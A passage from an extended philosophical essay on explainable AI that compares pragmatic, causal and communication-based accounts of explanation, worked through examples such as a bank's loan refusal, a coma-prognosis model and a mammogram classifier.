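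Now suppose a physician has to decide whether to use the model at a new hospital, where patients differ in age, genetics, wealth and environment. She can deploy it immediately or wait for costly tests on local patients. To deploy it responsibly, she needs reason to believe that the correlations in the equation will hold in the new population. One of the most important predictors is activity in the default mode network, a set of connected brain areas. Studies have found that childhood poverty, meditation, depression, antidepressants, inflammation and Alzheimer's disease all affect baseline activity in this network. If they also affect it after a brain injury, and are more or less common among the new patients, the predictions could fail for all of those patients or only for some groups. Neuroscientists don't yet know whether this will happen. The model is therefore only partly explainable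 for this purpose, because the physician knows which risks to look into but not whether the predictions will hold.

A doctor who already uses the model has to weigh its predictions against other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme associated with recovery. If one patient has a predicted score of 18 and a negative test, and another has a score of 13 and a positive test, the doctor has to decide which of them should get treatment first.

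How much a second positive result should change a doctor's prediction depends partly on whether the test and the model detect the same thing. Suppose that recovery and non-recovery start out equally likely, and that each positive result is four times as common among patients who recover as among those who don't. If the two results are independent within each group, two positives raise the odds of recovery to 16 to 1. If the brain activity that the model measures also produces the enzyme that the test measures, the second result may add nothing, leaving the odds at 4 to 1. A hospital could collect data on how the results are related, but ten kinds of evidence would mean checking 45 pairs. A doctor who understood the biology would know which pairs to worry about.

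Neither doctor knows the mechanisms behind the correlations. These are causes in the patient's body, and inspecting the model would not reveal them. The pragmatic account can therefore require causes, and in this case it requires more of them than Baron does, since he wants only the causes of the model's output. It requires them because of the doctors' purpose and what they can't easily find out in other ways. Nyrup and Robinson stipulate that the physician at the new hospital must decide without new data. If she could easily run the model on a few hundred local patients whose outcomes she knew, she could check its accuracy there without knowing why the correlations hold.

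Other purposes don't require this knowledge. Sendak and colleagues built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They found that clinicians weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. The clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. The hospital also had two specially trained nurses who monitored the tool and translated its outputs into actions for the doctors. Nyrup and Robinson take this as a sign that clinicians need practical experience with a model as well as explanations of it.

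It seems odd to call the coma model unexplainable when its whole equation fits on a line. A critic could say that the model is perfectly explainable and that the doctors only lack evidence of its reliability. Nyrup and Robinson's view is compatible with this, because they don't claim that the missing information would be an explanation *of* the model, only that the audience needs it to draw the right inferences. But then a discovery about the brain could make the model more explainable without anyone changing the model or learning anything new about how it computes its scores.

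### Understanding without true explanations

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), reaches a pragmatic position by another route, replacing the goal of explanation with that of understanding. Philosophers of science traditionally require explanations to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for the decisions of an opaque model such as a deep neural network, whose outputs depend on millions of interacting values. Understanding, however, can rest on a representation that is partly false. A subway map gets the distances and the positions of the tunnels wrong, and these inaccuracies help passengers understand the network, provided that the lines, stations and intersections are right. Similarly, an engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false.

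Páez recommends surrogate models for the same reason. A good surrogate has to match the original model closely enough, have clearly stated limits, and make sense to its intended users. The right balance depends on what those users know and how much time they have. Doctors and parole officers, for example, won't become computer scientists. There was little evidence about which formats people find easiest. Páez cites an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which decision tables worked better than decision trees and written rules on credit-scoring problems, but the participants were 51 business students and the examples were very simple.

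The argument about truth relies on the overly strict assumption that a true explanation requires access to the model's inner workings or to the complete set of causes. Watson's doctor, who reruns Jack's record with a lower heart rate, has neither, but still learns something true about what caused the diagnosis. Páez also mentions the randomness in neural network training, but this doesn't stop anyone from rerunning a trained network. Páez would reply that changing inputs and watching the result gives only weakly supported generalisations, and that proper what-if reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works.

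Páez wants that knowledge partly because the patterns in past data may not hold in future data. But it may not be enough. The physician at the new hospital can understand everything about how the coma model works and still be unable to tell whether its patterns will hold for her patients.

Despite the emphasis on users, Páez wants understanding to be objective. He objects that van Fraassen's theory makes explanation subjective, and that using "explanation" for anything that helps people understand a model risks trivialising the word.

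### Could anything be an explanation?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made the best-known version of this complaint in 1987. They noticed that van Fraassen's formal theory puts no limits on the relevance relation R. In their example, the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class is his dying on other days of that year, and R is a relation of astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then satisfies R, and astrology may even predict the date. By van Fraassen's definition, the description would explain why Kennedy died on that day. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that the theory allows almost anything to explain almost anything.

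They presented van Fraassen with a dilemma. If R has no limits, anything can count as an explanation. If R has limits, some objective virtue must make a theory explanatory beyond its fit with what people observe, and van Fraassen's wider philosophy of science does not allow for such a virtue.

Lloyd and Anderson respond that Kitcher and Salmon misread van Fraassen, who wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context then chooses among the scientifically relevant factors. Accepted science does not recognize astral influence, so he too would reject the question about Kennedy. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context, while Wayne still takes van Fraassen to put no restrictions on R. Van Fraassen's text gives some support to both readings. When discussing why an electrical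 conductor warped, he allows that even witches' spells might count as relevant, and he leaves evaluating the answer to a later stage.

On Lloyd and Anderson's reading, the limit depends on which science a community accepts. People with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence shouldn't reject a question about it, though they can say they don't know the answer. Lloyd and Anderson don't see this as a weakness, because people can only find out what is objectively relevant through the best theories available.

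Nyrup and Robinson can't give this reply, since their definition doesn't mention accepted science. They address the objection with their own example, in which an AI system predicts that a coma patient won't recover and the relatives ask why. The relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true. Nyrup and Robinson accept that information about the stars would then be a good explanation.

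Nyrup and Robinson think it is less alarming than it sounds that a good explanation depends on its purpose. Whether something is big also depends on a standard. An 18-centimetre insect is big and an 18-centimetre human is not, yet nobody concludes that sizes are subjective. Likewise, an explanation that is good in one strange context may be bad in nearly all others. People usually want a story that is true as well as coherent, and astrology fails whenever truth is one of the purposes. One can also criticise the narrow purpose itself. Giving relatives only a comforting story is paternalistic and perhaps manipulative, and medical ethics entitles them to truthful information. Nyrup and Robinson prefer to argue about this openly as a question of ethics, partly because they want to leave room for the view that a dying patient's need for a meaningful story sometimes comes first.

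The reply works well when people can agree on the purpose, but it leaves the explainer a lot of power when they can't. In the earlier example, the bank blames Sara's savings when the cause was her suburb. If its managers are discussing how to handle complaints and care only about keeping refused applicants calm, blaming her savings may be an excellent explanation for that purpose. Nyrup and Robinson can say that the managers have the wrong purpose, and that the explanation is a bad one in any conversation about whether Sara can contest the decision. But Sara's most natural complaint would be that her savings aren't why the bank refused her. That complaint is about the facts, and it would be correct even if no one had thought of contesting the decision.

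One could repair the definition by always requiring the information to be true, or at least true enough in the way a subway map is. This would exclude both the astrologer and the bank managers. But Nyrup and Robinson would have to stop treating truth as just one more purpose, which they regard as an advantage of their view. The repair wouldn't require the information to be causal, because astrologers already make many causal claims and the problem is that those claims are false.

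An explanation can be true and still cite irrelevant facts, such as John Jones's birth control pills. If the purpose involves predicting the effects of a change, the pragmatic account excludes such facts, as Woodward's does, because they support the wrong inferences. The two accounts differ when the purpose involves no such predictions. A pragmatist can then accept a true explanation that cites no causes.

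## Explanations that cite no causes

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that explanations of a model's outputs can't strictly be causal. A model is a mathematical object, so its output depends on its input the way a formula's value depends on the numbers in it. Buijsman's earlier account of explanatory depth relied on Woodward's causal theory. The new account keeps most of that theory but drops the claim that the dependence is causal.

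### The model and the computer that runs it

One of Buijsman's two reasons is that people define and analyse models as mathematics. Someone asking for an explanation wants to know how the fitted function behaves, such as how it treats savings. An account of the electrical activity in the bank's server wouldn't help.

The other reason is that models are software. If the bank moves its model to a new server and scraps the old server, it still has the same model. Buijsman therefore follows philosophers who treat a program as an abstract specification that someone creates for a purpose and a machine can carry out. The specification also sets a standard of correctness. A computer can run a program wrongly, which would be impossible if the program were whatever the computer did.

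Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, take the opposite view of a neural network that classifies mammograms. They describe each layer's operations as causal processes and the signals between layers as causal interactions. Buijsman agrees that causal processes take place in the computer but denies that they are what people want explained.

Buijsman's reasons show that a model is abstract more clearly than they show that Sara's question is about something abstract. An abstract function can't refuse anyone a loan. The refusal was an event in which a particular computer processed a particular form, and like other events, it had causes.

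### Dependence without causes

Buijsman replaces causation with counterfactual dependence. If the input had been different, the output could have been different, and if the training data had been different, training could have produced another function. For example, some facial recognition systems were far less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced the gap to training data of mostly light-skinned faces, and more representative data narrowed it significantly.

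Counterfactuals are awkward in mathematics because mathematical truths are necessary. Since 2 + 2 couldn't be 5, it is hard to say what would follow if it were. Baron, who defends the causal account of explainable AI, proposed an answer with Colyvan and Ripley in 2020. They allow impossible worlds, and count "if A, then B" as true when some world with both A and B is closer to ours than any world with A but not B. Questions about Sara's form hardly need impossible worlds, because one can answer them by evaluating the same function at another point, without changing arithmetic.

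Buijsman then restates Woodward's conditions for an intervention without the word "cause". Someone who changes the savings entry sets it independently of whatever determined it before. The change reaches the output only through the function, and it needn't alter anything else in the system. Buijsman concludes that researchers can use structural equations for a model without treating them as causal.

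### Why explanation runs from input to output

An equation doesn't show which quantity explains the other. Suppose a simple model computes a score by dividing savings by 1,000. Either number can then be calculated from the other. Yet Sara's savings explain her score and not the reverse, just as a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow.

Some philosophers argue that an input determines the output, but many inputs could have produced the same output, so there is no definite fact about how the input would have differed if the output had been different. Marc Lange objects that there is a definite fact once someone specifies enough details. If a mother shares 23 strawberries equally among three children, each gets 7 and 2 are left over, and one can calculate the original 23 from the number of children, each child's share and the remainder. Buijsman adds that counterfactual explanations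 of loan decisions already work backwards from the desired output to the nearest input that produces it.

Buijsman's own solution relies on the order in which a program runs. The program computes later values from earlier ones, so changing the savings entry changes the score, but overwriting the score doesn't change the savings entry. Buijsman is willing to ground this direction of dependence in the causal processes of the computers that run the program.

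This concedes a lot to the causal account. An interventionist would look for causes by overwriting a value and watching what changes, and here the causes are in the machine. Buijsman could instead appeal only to the order of steps in the abstract specification, but would then have to say why an earlier step explains a later one.

### What the dispute changes in practice

Both sides would run the same tests on Sara's form. People who study the insides of networks also change parts of them to see what happens, and *Mechanistic?* (2024) calls these changes "causal interventions". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) draws on theories of causation to explain computation in networks. Buijsman can accept the same experiments and interpret the results differently.

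The results are the same on either view as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works, a condition that Buijsman states. Suppose a memory fault corrupts Sara's score, and the computer prints a refusal although the function gives an approval for her form. An explanation of the function couldn't account for the refusal. Sara would need to know about the fault, which is a cause in the machine. Erasmus and colleagues similarly think that we can usually take the hardware for granted when explaining a classification, until something suggests that the hardware affects it.

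The dispute changes little when nothing has gone wrong. Baron's requirement would be that people learn what an output depended on, instead of what caused it. The bank would still have to tell Sara about her suburb if the result depended on it.

### Explanations by constraint

Buijsman has a better case against requiring causes when it comes to explanations by constraint, which show that something had to be true whatever the causes were. The example is a fairness theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. As Buijsman presents it, if a condition is more common in one group than in another, a test generally can't give both groups the same chance of a positive result, the same detection rate and the same rate of correct negatives.

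Suppose that 20% of women and 10% of men carry a disease, and that in both sexes a test flags 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers. Out of 100 women, it flags 18 carriers and 8 non-carriers, a total of 26. Out of 100 men, it flags 9 carriers and 9 non-carriers, a total of 18. The developers could make these totals equal only by giving women and men different error rates, or by using a test that can't tell carriers from non-carriers. This explanation of why developers keep meeting the trade-off is arithmetic and includes no causes.

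Baron's argument still holds despite the example, because the argument concerns why a particular output occurred. But the example means that a causal account of individual outputs can't cover everything people want explained about models.

Buijsman's other example is less convincing. Large networks often do well on new cases, although with so many weights they might be expected to memorise their training data and do badly. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's information bottleneck theory may explain why. According to the theory, training first stores more and more information about the inputs, then discards much of what doesn't help with prediction. Buijsman calls this an explanation by constraint because the theory describes a trade-off that every learning method faces. But Buijsman also says that networks would have memorised much more without the second phase, and a phase of training that improves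 later performance looks like a cause.

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) suggests specifying both what someone wants explained and what is supposed to explain it. The bottleneck theory uses the network and its training procedure to explain how the learned function behaves in general, whereas Sara wants one output explained. She may not be interested in the network for its own sake, but facts about it and its training could still help explain her result.

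### Whether a model can be too complex to explain

Erasmus and colleagues defend the claim that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon doesn't make the phenomenon less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. They apply four classical accounts of explanation to the mammogram network. It has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images to sort breast tissue into four classes of density. It agreed with expert radiologists 77% of the time in testing and 90% in a clinic.

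| Account | What an explanation is | Explaining the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A valid deduction from true premises, at least one of them a law | Deduce a classification from the weights, the pixel values and the rule that the most probable class wins |
| Inductive-statistical | An argument that uses a statistical law to show that something was probable | Infer the network's accuracy from its training procedure and data |
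| Causal-mechanical | A description of the causal processes and interactions that led to an event | Trace the signals through the layers to the output |
| New mechanist | A description of the parts and activities that regularly bring a phenomenon about | Show how nodes and layers turn an image into a classification |

The first two accounts come from Hempel and don't require causes. Erasmus and colleagues argue that on all four accounts, an explanation is still an explanation however much detail it contains. A deduction with a million premises is as valid as one with three, and a complicated mechanism is still a mechanism. But complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and understanding depends partly on the audience. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that people understand better, for example by approximating a network with a decision tree.

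Much of what Nyrup and Robinson call explainability is therefore what Erasmus and colleagues call understandability. With either pair of terms, one can say that Sara can't do anything with a list of weights. Erasmus and colleagues would add that the list, together with her form, still explains why she was refused.

Erasmus and colleagues' account relies on a very permissive notion of explanation. In a standard example, someone explains why salt dissolved and adds that a magician had put a hex on it. Erasmus and colleagues think the irrelevant addition makes a deductive explanation much worse but doesn't stop it from being one. Salmon argued that such additions do disqualify an explanation, using the example of John Jones, a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant.

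Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that the four accounts leave out an important fifth, Kitcher's unificationism. For Kitcher, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning they strictly limit what one can substitute into them. Newtonian mechanics meets these criteria well, since a few laws yield planetary orbits, projectile paths and tides, and one can substitute only quantities such as masses, positions and velocities.

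The mammogram network is stringent enough, because its inputs can only be numbers that represent pixels. But it covers only images of breast tissue, and a derivation of its output needs a premise for every weight. One could join these premises into a single sentence, but Prasetya dismisses this as a trick. Complexity can therefore make a network unexplainable on the unificationist account.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, though a less impressive one. But Kitcher wanted to exclude explanations that cite irrelevant factors, such as the hex on hexed salt or John Jones's pills. He could do so by counting only derivations from the best-unifying set, since separate patterns for salt with and without hexes unify less than one pattern for all salt. If less unifying derivations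 also count, this no longer excludes the irrelevant explanations.

Erasmus and Brunet also argue that unification is a test for whole theories, not single explanations, and that research on AI passes it to some degree. The same training method works for many systems, and the mammogram network's architecture can also sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories. These facts may help explain why networks of this kind learn well, but they don't explain why this network classified one woman's tissue as dense, because that depends on its weights. Like Prasetya, Erasmus and Brunet conclude that one should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable.

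### A cause is not a justification

Someone who asks why a model produced an output may want a reason to accept it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose argument Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*, points out that the causal process behind the output doesn't straightforwardly provide one. Citing that process would be like explaining a person's answer by describing how their neurons fired.

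If the bank gave Sara a complete record of how her suburb lowered her score, she would know how the refusal came about, but not whether living in that suburb is a good reason to refuse anyone a loan.

The comparison with neurons makes causes look less relevant to justification than they are. A pupil who says "12, because I added 7 and 5" gives a cause of the answer that also supports it. The report about neurons fails partly because it describes causes at an unhelpful level. A justification can also mislead when it leaves out the cause. The bank could correctly say that people with savings as low as Sara's often default, even though its model had used only her suburb. To contest the decision, she needs to know what the model relied on and whether it was a good reason.

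Krishnan concludes that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as fairness, and that people should consider other means too. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends one such means, computational reliabilism, for people who want grounds for believing an output. On this view, the grounds come from external evidence that the algorithm is reliable, rather than from its inner workings, where many people look for them. A radiologist could then be justified in trusting the mammogram network without knowing how it reached a classification. This would help Sara less, because a model that is right about most applicants may still be wrong about her.

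### Giving up "explanation"

Páez proposed in 2019 that understanding should be the goal, and in *Axe the X in XAI* recommends replacing "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". The paper starts by disputing the claim by Erasmus and colleagues that even opaque models' predictions always have explanations. Páez thinks this claim is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced a prediction, whether or not anyone knows what that was, and false if an explanation is a true description that someone can give.

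Part of the argument is that a network's weights aren't laws. Hempel said a law must be general and can't be a summary of particular facts, whereas a description of a trained network lists particular facts about its weights. But the function those weights define also applies to images that nobody has taken yet. Páez acknowledges this elsewhere in the chapter, comparing models to laws of nature because they allow infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs.

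Páez also claims that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would predict equally well. The weights are indeed not identifiable from the training data, which don't single out one set, but the bank's computer stores a particular set that anyone with access can read. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes researchers reading every parameter of a trained language model, recording how each component responds to a prompt, and altering both the parameters and the responses. The article adds that these numbers don't amount to an explanation and are little use for predicting the response to a new prompt. So Páez is right that access to the weights isn't enough for understanding, but wrong that no one can describe them truthfully.

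On the causal accounts, Páez sides with Buijsman. Numbers pass between the nodes of a network, so talk of causes there is "purely analogical".

Páez proposes a practical test of understanding in place of explanation. People understand a system to the extent that they can use what they know about it, for example to work out what would happen if something changed, to repair the system or to game it. Knowing a cause isn't enough. In an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming, but doesn't understand why the planet warms unless she also understands something of the greenhouse effect.

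Researchers can test this kind of understanding by observing what people do. Alqaraawi and colleagues showed participants maps of the image regions that mattered most to a network's classifications, and found that the maps helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. Such checks are not routine. In a survey by Keane and colleagues, cited by Páez, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included user studies.

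The test also handles the case where bank managers blame Sara's savings to keep her calm. Since she would make wrong predictions about other applicants, Páez can say that she doesn't understand the model, without requiring everything she believes about it to be true.

Páez still recommends surrogate models, as long as they are "true enough". One example is Letham and colleagues' set of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which performed about as well as some more complicated methods. But those rules are themselves a predictor fitted to patient data. They show that a readable model can sometimes replace an opaque one, but they don't show that it helps anyone understand the opaque one.

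Páez also wants surrogates to be "causal enough", meaning that they should show how the parts of a system depend on each other in as much detail as the context requires. Scientists may need a detailed causal map, while other users may manage with a small decision tree and tolerate some spurious correlations. Replacing "explanation" with "understanding" therefore doesn't settle how much causal information a given person needs.

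## An account that combines causes with communication

Agreeing that explanations should be "causal enough" for the people who receive them would not settle which causes to mention to whom. One family of views holds that explanations state causes, and that the listener's situation determines which causes are worth mentioning. In *Scientific Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Angela Potochnik says that an explanation must depict what in the world is responsible for the thing explained and must be able to create understanding in its audience. If this is right, the causal and pragmatic accounts partly answer different questions.

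### What the listener already knows

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines explanation relative to what the listener knows. It borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A listener who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, but not what Johansson did for a living, needs to hear that he worked for years in asbestos manufacturing, while one who knows about the job needs to hear how asbestos fibres are connected with cancer.

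In the basic definition, the listener knows the causal model but not all the facts. K is the set of situations the listener considers possible. A fact X = x explains an outcome relative to K if:

1. the outcome occurs in every situation in K;
2. X = x is a sufficient cause of the outcome in every situation in K where X = x is true;
3. no smaller part of X = x meets condition 2;
4. X = x is true in some situations in K and false in others, so the listener doesn't already know it.

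Roughly, a fact is a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome, perhaps with some other variables set to values they didn't actually have. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match, and either match is enough to burn down the forest. The forest would have burned without the first arsonist, but he still counts as a cause because if the other had dropped nothing, the fire would have depended on his match. A falling barometer is not a cause of rain, since making it rise wouldn't stop the rain.

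Condition 2 rules out some explanations that most people would accept, such as a holiday in the Canary Islands as the explanation for Victoria's tan. If the listener thinks it possible that the islands were cloudy and she went to a tanning salon, the holiday fails the condition unless sunshine is added to the explanation. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday alone a partial explanation, with a goodness of 0.9 if the listener is 90% sure that it was sunny.

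Their general definition also allows for uncertainty about the causal model, in which case an explanation combines facts with causal information. But it keeps condition 4, which fits badly with the Johansson example. Under that condition, saying that he worked with asbestos and that asbestos causes cancer isn't an explanation for a listener who knows about his job, because the listener already knows the first half.

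*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies the later version to neural networks. This version drops the requirement that the fact be unknown. Here the situations are images, and an explanation is, roughly, a minimal set of pixel values that is enough for the network's label. The explanation depends heavily on which images one considers. Tumours are so rare that, across brain scans of ordinary people, a single well-chosen pixel can score highly as an explanation of the label "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern instead consider patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and require a score very close to perfect. For the same network, the explanation then has to cover all the most likely tumour sites.

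### Alice's tan

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) adds a speaker who chooses what to say. In its version of the tan example, Alice returns from a work trip to Rome, her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was in Rome. Bob knows she would have a tan if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she went to a tanning salon. These three yes-or-no facts can combine in eight ways, five of which produce a tan.

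| In Rome? | Sunny in Rome? | Went to a salon? | Did Rome cause the tan? | Did the salon cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

When Rome and the salon would each have been enough, Harding and colleagues count both as causes.

They begin with a "literal listener", who takes "because" to mean that the fact cited was a cause and discards every situation in which it wasn't:

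P(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) × 1[m is true in s]

Here s is a situation, m is the message, and the last term is 1 if the message is true in that situation and 0 otherwise. "Because I was in Rome" leaves two situations possible. If all five were equally likely beforehand, each of the two now has a probability of one half. Alice didn't say that it was sunny, but Bob can infer it because being in Rome couldn't have caused her tan otherwise. "Because of the tanning salon" would leave four situations possible, and Bob still wouldn't know whether she had been in Rome or what the weather was like.

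If Bob knows that it rained in Rome all week, he considers only two situations possible before Alice speaks. Rome isn't a cause in either, so her answer fits neither. He could also have worked out for himself that she went to a salon. If he knows instead that she was in Rome, her answer still tells him that it was sunny. Condition 4 in Halpern and Pearl's definition would reject that answer, but for Harding and colleagues' literal listener it is only less informative than before.

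### Choosing what to say

The speaker's choice depends on the listener's decision problem, which consists of the actions he could take and a reward for each action in each situation. Harding and colleagues' speaker favours messages with a high value of

Σₐ π(a | m) R(a, s) − Cost(m)

where π(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after hearing m, R(a, s) is the reward for that action in the actual situation, and Cost(m) is the effort of producing and understanding the message. An explanation is good to the extent that the listener does better with it than without it.

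Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks why. He doesn't know whether the thatch alone caused the fire, the drought alone did, both were necessary, or either was enough. In fact both were necessary. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out one of his four possibilities. But Bob is wondering whether to replace his roof, so the answer about thatch is more useful to him.

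The paper's example would illustrate this point more clearly with different numbers. Replacing the roof has a reward of 0, and keeping it has a reward of 1 if drought alone causes fires and −1 otherwise. If Bob thinks the four possibilities are equally likely, keeping the roof has an expected reward of −0.5, so replacing it is already the better choice before Alice says anything. Her choice of answer affects him only if he sometimes picks the worse action, which the model allows. It would matter more if he began 70% sure that drought alone causes fires and gave each of the other possibilities a 10% chance. He would then keep his roof after hearing about the drought and replace it after hearing about the thatch.

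Harding and colleagues also describe a "pragmatic listener", who considers why the speaker chose one message over another. For example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week, and Charlie is cross. Bob asks Alice why, and she has time to mention only one cause. She says he was late. Bob already knew this, but he can infer that the forgotten birthday didn't matter, because otherwise Alice would have mentioned it to help him apologise properly. A good explanation can therefore cite a cause the listener already knew.

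### One refusal, two listeners

The bank's refusal of Sara can have the same structure as Alice's tan. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who lives in a listed suburb, and anyone who has both low savings and many open accounts. Sara meets both conditions.

An auditor knows the bank's rule but hasn't seen Sara's form, so five situations are possible. The explanation "because of her savings" narrows them to two, while "because of her suburb" narrows them only to four. But if the auditor is investigating whether the bank refuses people because of where they live, the answer about her suburb is more useful because it settles the question. The answer about savings leaves open whether her suburb would have been enough for a refusal.

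Sara knows what is on her form but not which rule the bank uses, so the possible situations for her differ in the rule. "Because of your savings" is true by the standard that Harding and colleagues apply to Alice's tan. But if Sara heard that, she might save for a year and then be refused again because of her suburb. A helpful loan officer who knew that she wanted to reapply would tell her that the bank refuses everyone from her suburb. The auditor already knows that rule and needs only to hear that Sara lives in that suburb.

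### What the account derives

Philosophers have proposed various virtues of good explanations, such as brevity. Harding and colleagues argue that several of these follow from their model and need not be assumed. New information is usually better because repeating what the listener knows seldom improves his decisions. "Red" explains the trained pigeon's peck better than "scarlet" because someone who hears "scarlet" will wrongly infer that the pigeon ignores other reds. Shorter explanations are often better because they take less effort to communicate, but not always. If two flatmates drank Bob's milk and he wants to confront whoever did it, naming both may be worth the extra words.

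The model also predicts when people will cite an unusual cause. If the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to do, she can imagine him playing a game in which he changes one variable and wins if this changes the outcome. Suppose that 10% of houses are thatched and there is a drought 80% of the time. If a fire requires both, changing the thatch makes a difference 80% of the time and changing the drought only 10%, so she should cite the thatch, which is rarer. If either alone can cause a fire, changing the thatch makes a difference 20% of the time and changing the drought 90%, so she should cite the drought.

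Experiments have found that people's choices follow this pattern. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, found that listeners can also reason from an explanation back to the causes. People who knew how the causes combined inferred which cause was normal, and people who knew whether the cited cause was normal inferred how the causes combined. Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I explain*, varied the listener's goals and available actions across twelve conditions. As their model predicted, people tended to choose explanations that conveyed the best intervention for the listener.

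Some of the derivations are less impressive because they depend on what Harding and colleagues put into the model. The preference for brevity comes from a penalty on length, and the preference for relationships that hold in many circumstances comes from a game that rewards control. Still, the model can also explain exceptions to novelty and minimality, which Halpern and Pearl made strict conditions. The experiments support the model as a description of how people explain things to each other, but they don't test whether explanations chosen this way help anyone understand a neural network.

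### Different places to intervene

In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) also starts from Woodward's theory of causation but concludes that there are several kinds of explanation, none of which can replace the others. Each kind identifies a different place to intervene.

Diagnostic explanations identify what in a model led to a particular output, and Yao includes LIME and Shapley values among them. Expectation explanations describe how a model behaves in general. Explication explanations make an output understandable to a particular person, and role explanations justify using the model for a certain job. In Sara's case, the four kinds might lead someone, respectively, to correct an entry on her form, choose a different type of model, rewrite the refusal letter, or have a staff member review refusals.

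Yao compares diagnostic tools to an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder can show which readings were abnormal before a crash, but investigators also look at the crew, maintenance and regulations, and recommend ways to prevent another accident.

Harding and colleagues need fewer kinds of explanation. They think the doctor, the barrister and the others who explain van Fraassen's road accident all cite parts of one causal model, but to listeners who face different decisions. If the doctor had witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, talking about haemorrhages would be unhelpful, even though she is a doctor.

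Much of Yao's classification fits this approach. The entries on Sara's form, the type of model and the bank's review procedure can all be causes of the refusal in a large enough causal model. A clearer letter would only make the message easier for her to understand, which Harding and colleagues treat as a matter of cost. Role explanations fit less easily, because even a complete causal model wouldn't settle whether the bank *should* use a model to make these decisions.

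### What "because" has to mean

Harding and colleagues assume that "because" conveys dependence, typically causal dependence. This lets them answer Kitcher and Salmon's objection to van Fraassen. The positions of the planets didn't cause Kennedy's death, so they don't explain it, whatever the listener's interests. Likewise, John Jones's birth control pills didn't prevent a pregnancy, so they don't explain why he didn't get pregnant.

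Nyrup and Robinson, who give the most permissive pragmatic account, reject this assumption. They require only that the information support the inferences an audience needs for its purpose. The clinicians who used the sepsis tool wanted to know how its developers had validated it. Harding and colleagues could call this useful information but not an explanation, since it doesn't say why the tool gave a particular warning. The disagreement is partly about words, but it would matter to a hospital that had promised to buy only "explainable" systems. The combined account is more convincing for why-questions like Sara's than for everything people want when they ask for explainability.

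The account need not be limited to causes. Harding and colleagues note that their model can handle any dependence that structural equations can describe, so Buijsman could accept it while denying that a machine learning model's inputs cause its outputs.

Another gap is that Harding and colleagues' formulas score a message by the actions it leads to, without requiring it to be true. The most useful answer is true in all their examples, but a falsehood could in principle score higher. If the only reward were for keeping Sara calm, the bank managers' false story about her savings might score highly. One could fix this by allowing only messages that are true in the actual situation. Halpern and Pearl mention that a similar requirement can be added to their definition, and the speakers in the model that Kirfel and colleagues tested in 2024 value accuracy as well as relevance.

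### What the speaker has to know

In their examples, Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker wants only to help. Bob trusted Alice to tell him if Charlie minded about the birthday, so he could infer from her silence that Charlie didn't. If the bank tells Sara that it refused her because of her savings, she may likewise infer that her suburb made no difference. Under the rule described above, her inference would be false even though the bank's statement was true. Someone who doesn't trust the bank has good reason to want the full list of causes that Baron recommends, even if most of them are useless for her next decision.

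The speaker also has to know something about the listener, which is difficult for software that explains decisions to thousands of people. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) describes a way for the speaker to learn from data on listeners' preferences instead. A speaker program describes an image, and a listener program uses the description to guess an image classifier's prediction without seeing the image. The method made the listeners' guesses more accurate. But guessing a prediction is easier than identifying its cause. Hearing about a collar might help a listener guess "cat" even if the classifier had ignored the collar.

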